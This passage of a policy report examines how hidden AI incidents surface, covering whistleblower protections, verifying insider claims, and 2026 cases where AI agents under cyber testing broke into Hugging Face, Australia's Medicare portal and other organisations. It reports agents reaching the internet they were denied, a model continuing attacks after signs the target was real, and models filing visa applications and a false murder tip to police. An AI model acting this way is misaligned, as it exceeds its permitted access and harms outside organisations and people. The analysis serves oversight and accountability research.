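San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* found that late changes weakened every provision of the bill to some degree, and that the bill's sponsor couldn't remember key details of the changes to the whistleblower section. Employees who successfully sue under the California law can recover their lawyers' fees. The proposed federal law would go further by entitling them to get their jobs back and receive double their lost wages, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

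The European rules protect more kinds of people. In November 2025 the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel through which people can report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions. People who used it had no protection specific to the AI Act until August 2026, when the Whistleblower Directive began to cover such reports if the person had reasonable grounds to believe they were true. If an employer punishes the person afterwards, it has to prove that it acted for another reason.

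Most of the largest AI developers are American, which limits the value of these rules. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but European law is unlikely to stop a Californian employer from firing them, and SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include foreign regulators.

A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would close some of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it through a fast-track procedure that any senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends in early January 2027.

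Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would also protect whistleblowers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state laws on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents. Employees who base a report on a developer's violation of one of those laws could then lose that basis, unless the federal duties that replaced the state law were as broad.

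States can also invite reports without passing a new law. In September 2026, New York's Attorney General asked workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*).

All 16 of AIWI's anonymous cases reached the public through journalists, the route the law protects least. SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to officials or inside the company. The European directive protects going public mainly when earlier reports produced no appropriate action in time, when the public is in imminent danger, or when an official report would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

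### Lawful dangers and trade secrets

Much of what an investigator wants to know doesn't involve a crime. A developer may lawfully shorten its safety tests, or use a model internally that it considers too risky to sell. In comments on a *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI (2025) suggested following a federal law for civil servants by protecting anyone who reasonably believes they are disclosing a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. SB 53 adopted this idea only for covered employees and only for catastrophic risks.

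A broad standard could, however, encourage people to publicise every internal disagreement about risk, and some of those people will be wrong. This is more a reason to control who receives a report than to leave the employee unprotected, since a regulator can investigate a mistaken warning quietly and close the file.

Concealing a danger can sometimes break the law even when the danger itself does not. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If a developer ran ten tests of whether its model could help to build a biological weapon and published only the three reassuring results, an employee could argue that the report was misleading and therefore illegal. Any employee could then report the concealment as a violation. Regulators and courts would still have to decide how selective a true statement must be before it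 counts as misleading.

Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law are a different obstacle because a useful tip often includes technical details that the company is entitled to protect. A 2016 US law gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore lack this immunity even if SB 53 protects them from being fired. Insiders can reduce the problem by describing where the evidence is without copying it. For example, a tip to request the evaluation reports from the second week of March reveals very little about how the model works.

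### Checking an insider's account

An insider's evidence is also filtered. Employees see only part of the company, remember some things better than others, and may have a grievance or a strong opinion about AI. Someone who saw a model fail a test in March may not know that it passed after the developer retrained it in April. The March results alone would be accurate but misleading, so an investigator should request results for the whole period up to release.

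Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that an employee would allege a hidden test failure if it had happened, and a 3 per cent chance if it hadn't. The allegation has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it would raise the estimated probability of a hidden failure from 5 per cent to 34 per cent. A second, independent employee with the same story would raise it to 84 per cent. But if the second employee only heard the story from the first, the estimate should stay at about 34 per cent. Investigators should therefore ask each person what they saw themselves and who told them the rest. They should ask before anything appears in the press, because later witnesses may unknowingly repeat what they have read.

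A better test is to use the account to predict something the investigator hasn't seen. Suppose the employee says that a folder holds three failed runs from 12 March. If the folder holds exactly those runs, that supports the account, because a false one would be very unlikely to get such details right. If the folder is missing, a cloud provider's bill may still show that a job of the right size ran that day. A document from the insider could be forged, but the investigator can check it against other copies, or against fingerprints of the company's records if the company deposited them with someone else.

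Some insiders' accounts will never be corroborated. Publishing all of them would eventually harm someone innocent, but requiring the company's confirmation would let it block true accusations. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI avoids both problems by allowing either the company's confirmation or independent evidence, but this works only if the investigator can obtain records that the company didn't choose.

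## How hidden incidents came to light

Insiders are only one source of hidden facts. The public learned about the main AI incidents of 2026 from a victim, a newspaper, a prime minister and the developers.

### The 2026 cases compared

In each case below, AI agents entered other organisations' systems while the developer or a contractor was testing them.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected learned | When the public learned | Who told the public first |
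|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 10–13 July | About 20 July | Hugging Face detected the attack itself, but learned who was responsible about ten days after it began | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email | Late September | The Australian prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic hadn't reached one of them by 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
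| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | By September | September | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Unclear | 18 September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Meta | Unclear | Late July at the latest | Unclear | By mid-September | Apparently Meta |

The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases arose in tests run by Irregular, a company that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's and Google's models had internet access they weren't supposed to have.

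A developer can conceal only what it knows about, so the time from discovery to disclosure matters more here than the total delay. Anthropic failed to notice its first three incidents for up to three months, but told the victims within three days of identifying them. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the Medicare breach and another four weeks to report it.

OpenAI also took a long time to realise that it had anything to disclose about Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that the evaluation continued despite an alert in June. These signs showed that agents could get out, but not that they would attack Hugging Face in July. Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI learned its agents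 were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI therefore probably stayed silent in the days after Hugging Face's announcement mostly because it didn't know that its agents were responsible.

### How the companies explained themselves

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as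 a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't justify waiting four weeks, because the agency needed only basic facts to start closing the hole. Still, a company determined to hide the breach would probably not have sent the email. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without it.

The Australian government caused some of the later delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual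 agreement, which shows that a victim can also have reasons to control when the public finds out.

Google said that Gemini had believed the companies' systems were part of the test and had stopped itself in each case before doing further damage. Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google had known about the incidents for at least seven weeks when the newspaper published its story.

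Google said it had notified authorities about the incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, and that it "ensured the three entities were made aware", according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. But its reason for not telling the public is weak. One of Anthropic's models also stopped after recognising that its target was real, and Anthropic published that case. If developers leave out incidents in which the model eventually stopped, outsiders can't work out how often models enter real systems or how often they stop.

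Meta said its case didn't involve a model escaping a secure test environment or carrying out an advanced attack. The statement describes how serious the incident was, but not when Meta learned of it or whom it told.

Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents quickly but later had to correct its explanation. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published six days after the company identified the incidents, described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. The models had been told they had no internet access, and in their reasoning they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

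In September, Anthropic acknowledged that what the models had written wasn't enough to support its strong claims about what they believed. Its researchers had rerun the model Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with clearer signs that the environment was real. Mythos 5 usually continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing the task. A developer that discloses an incident quickly may therefore repeat its model's misleading account in good faith, but waiting for a fuller analysis leaves the victims exposed.

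### What compulsory powers have added

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their July disclosures before publishing them, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Some covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the office can evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers are insufficient, so it doesn't have to rely only on the developer's evidence.

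In October the Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the incidents. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models that are still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who agrees only while the model stays inside its test environment, and who argues that the act applies once the model gets out and affects the EU market. All the incidents in the table happened during tests, so if a court rejected the official's reading, the Commission might be unable to obtain much of this evidence.

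The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. It also plans to subpoena other organisations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Records from a testing contractor or a cloud provider could show whether a developer's answers left anything out. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September.

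These inquiries can add to public knowledge only if the authorities publish what they find. The Australian process has already made new information public. At the October hearing, OpenAI had to explain its delay in public, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. In November, at a senator's request, the government released its emails and messages, which gave exact dates for both OpenAI's conduct and the government's. OpenAI did not control which of these records parliament received.

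Some American states also require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's high threshold for danger probably excludes all the incidents in the table, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries of the reports. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline from January 2027.

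On 9 October, after new disclosures by Anthropic, the White House announced a broader requirement that AI companies promptly notify affected parties and repair any damage. One of Anthropic's models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, and another had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police received the tip on 18 July but learned only in October that an AI model had sent it, and called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

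The White House called notification a national security duty, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, as TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* points out. A developer that quietly ignored this duty would therefore mainly risk damage to its reputation, and only if someone found out.

### One discovery led to most of the others

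The discovery of most known cases can be traced to the attack that Hugging Face noticed, and many might still be unknown if it had missed that attack. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular about the three incidents it had found, and Irregular informed the other affected developers before the end of the month. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during its own review after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

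Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion, and Services Australia learned of its own from OpenAI. Hugging Face, by contrast, had faced hundreds of agents over several days, which is much easier to notice than one agent copying a file. The incidents that victims discover themselves are therefore likely to be larger or more conspicuous than most.

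Developers can miss incidents too. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, an outside investigator, and found the fourth incident.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of catching each incident, it would have found all four about 6 per cent of the time. Finding all four is some evidence that the method works, but the incidents had the same cause, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The search could still have missed a different kind of incident.

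The public also knows about only some of the incidents that developers have found. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. The public can't identify most of these organisations. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, and some victims may have asked for secrecy. But anyone who studies only the famous cases will miss most of the incidents that OpenAI considered worth reporting.

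### Estimating the fraud that nobody detects

Researchers who study corporate fraud face the same problem. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undetected.

After Enron failed, US prosecutors charged its auditor, Arthur Andersen, with obstructing justice, and in 2002 Andersen's clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to look for problems that Andersen had missed. Investors, journalists and regulators were also suspicious of Andersen's former clients. Frauds that had started before the collapse were therefore more likely to come to light at these companies than elsewhere.

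Suppose, with invented numbers, that this extra scrutiny exposes fraud at 9 per cent of former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes it at 3 per cent of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, ordinary scrutiny catches

$$\frac{3\%}{9\%} = \frac{1}{3}$$

of all fraud. Dyck and colleagues' actual estimate was also about one third. They concluded that around 10 per cent of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 14 per cent.

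The estimate depends on both assumptions. If Andersen's clients had been twice as likely to commit fraud as other companies, the same figures would imply that ordinary scrutiny catches two thirds of fraud. Dyck and colleagues present evidence that Andersen's clients weren't unusually prone to fraud before the collapse. If the extra scrutiny had exposed only half of the fraud at those clients, ordinary scrutiny would catch one sixth. Because the extra scrutiny may have missed some fraud, they call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound.

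### Why AI has no comparable estimate

Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for AI incidents. Irregular's case is a little like Andersen's, because its problems led to sudden scrutiny of several of its clients. But faults in Irregular's tests helped cause the incidents, whereas Andersen's clients had committed the frauds themselves. Irregular's clients probably had more incidents of this kind than other developers, which would violate the assumption that both groups started with the same rate.

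There are also too few large AI developers for this kind of comparison. Several of them searched their records at about the same time after the Hugging Face attack, so none of those could serve as a control group. Developers also differ in how thoroughly they search and in what they count as an incident.

A regulator could instead compare periods within each company by choosing some weeks at random and having outside investigators search all the transcripts from those weeks. If they found 12 incidents and the developer had already reported 4 of them, the developer's usual process would have revealed at most about a third of the incidents in those weeks. The developer would have to preserve all its transcripts until the weeks were chosen, and the search would still miss incidents that left no transcript.

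### What a rise in disclosures means

The number of incidents that developers make public depends on how many occur, what share developers detect and what share of those they disclose. In an invented example, a rise from 2 public incidents to 8 could come from a change in any of these three factors.

| What changed | Incidents that occurred | Share detected | Share of those disclosed | Public incidents |
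|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20% | 25% | 2 |
| More incidents | 160 | 20% | 25% | 8 |
| Better detection | 40 | 80% | 25% | 8 |
| More candour | 40 | 20% | 100% | 8 |

Detection improved in 2026. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents. It also introduced alarms that go off during training when a model interacts with the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to Kwon, these alarms enabled OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

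Political pressure has probably also made developers more candid. But incidents may have become more common too, because more capable agents can enter more systems and developers run more agents. The rise in disclosures doesn't show how much each change contributed. For the same reason, a developer that reports many incidents isn't necessarily less safe than one that reports none, since the second may not have looked for any.

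To find out whether incidents are becoming more common, an investigator should count them by the date they happened, not the date they were disclosed, and search the whole period in the same way. OpenAI's review, which goes back to November 2025, could make this possible if the company published the number of incidents and the number of runs searched for each month. A rise in incidents per thousand similar runs would then be evidence of a real increase, as long as OpenAI had kept its older transcripts as completely as its recent ones.
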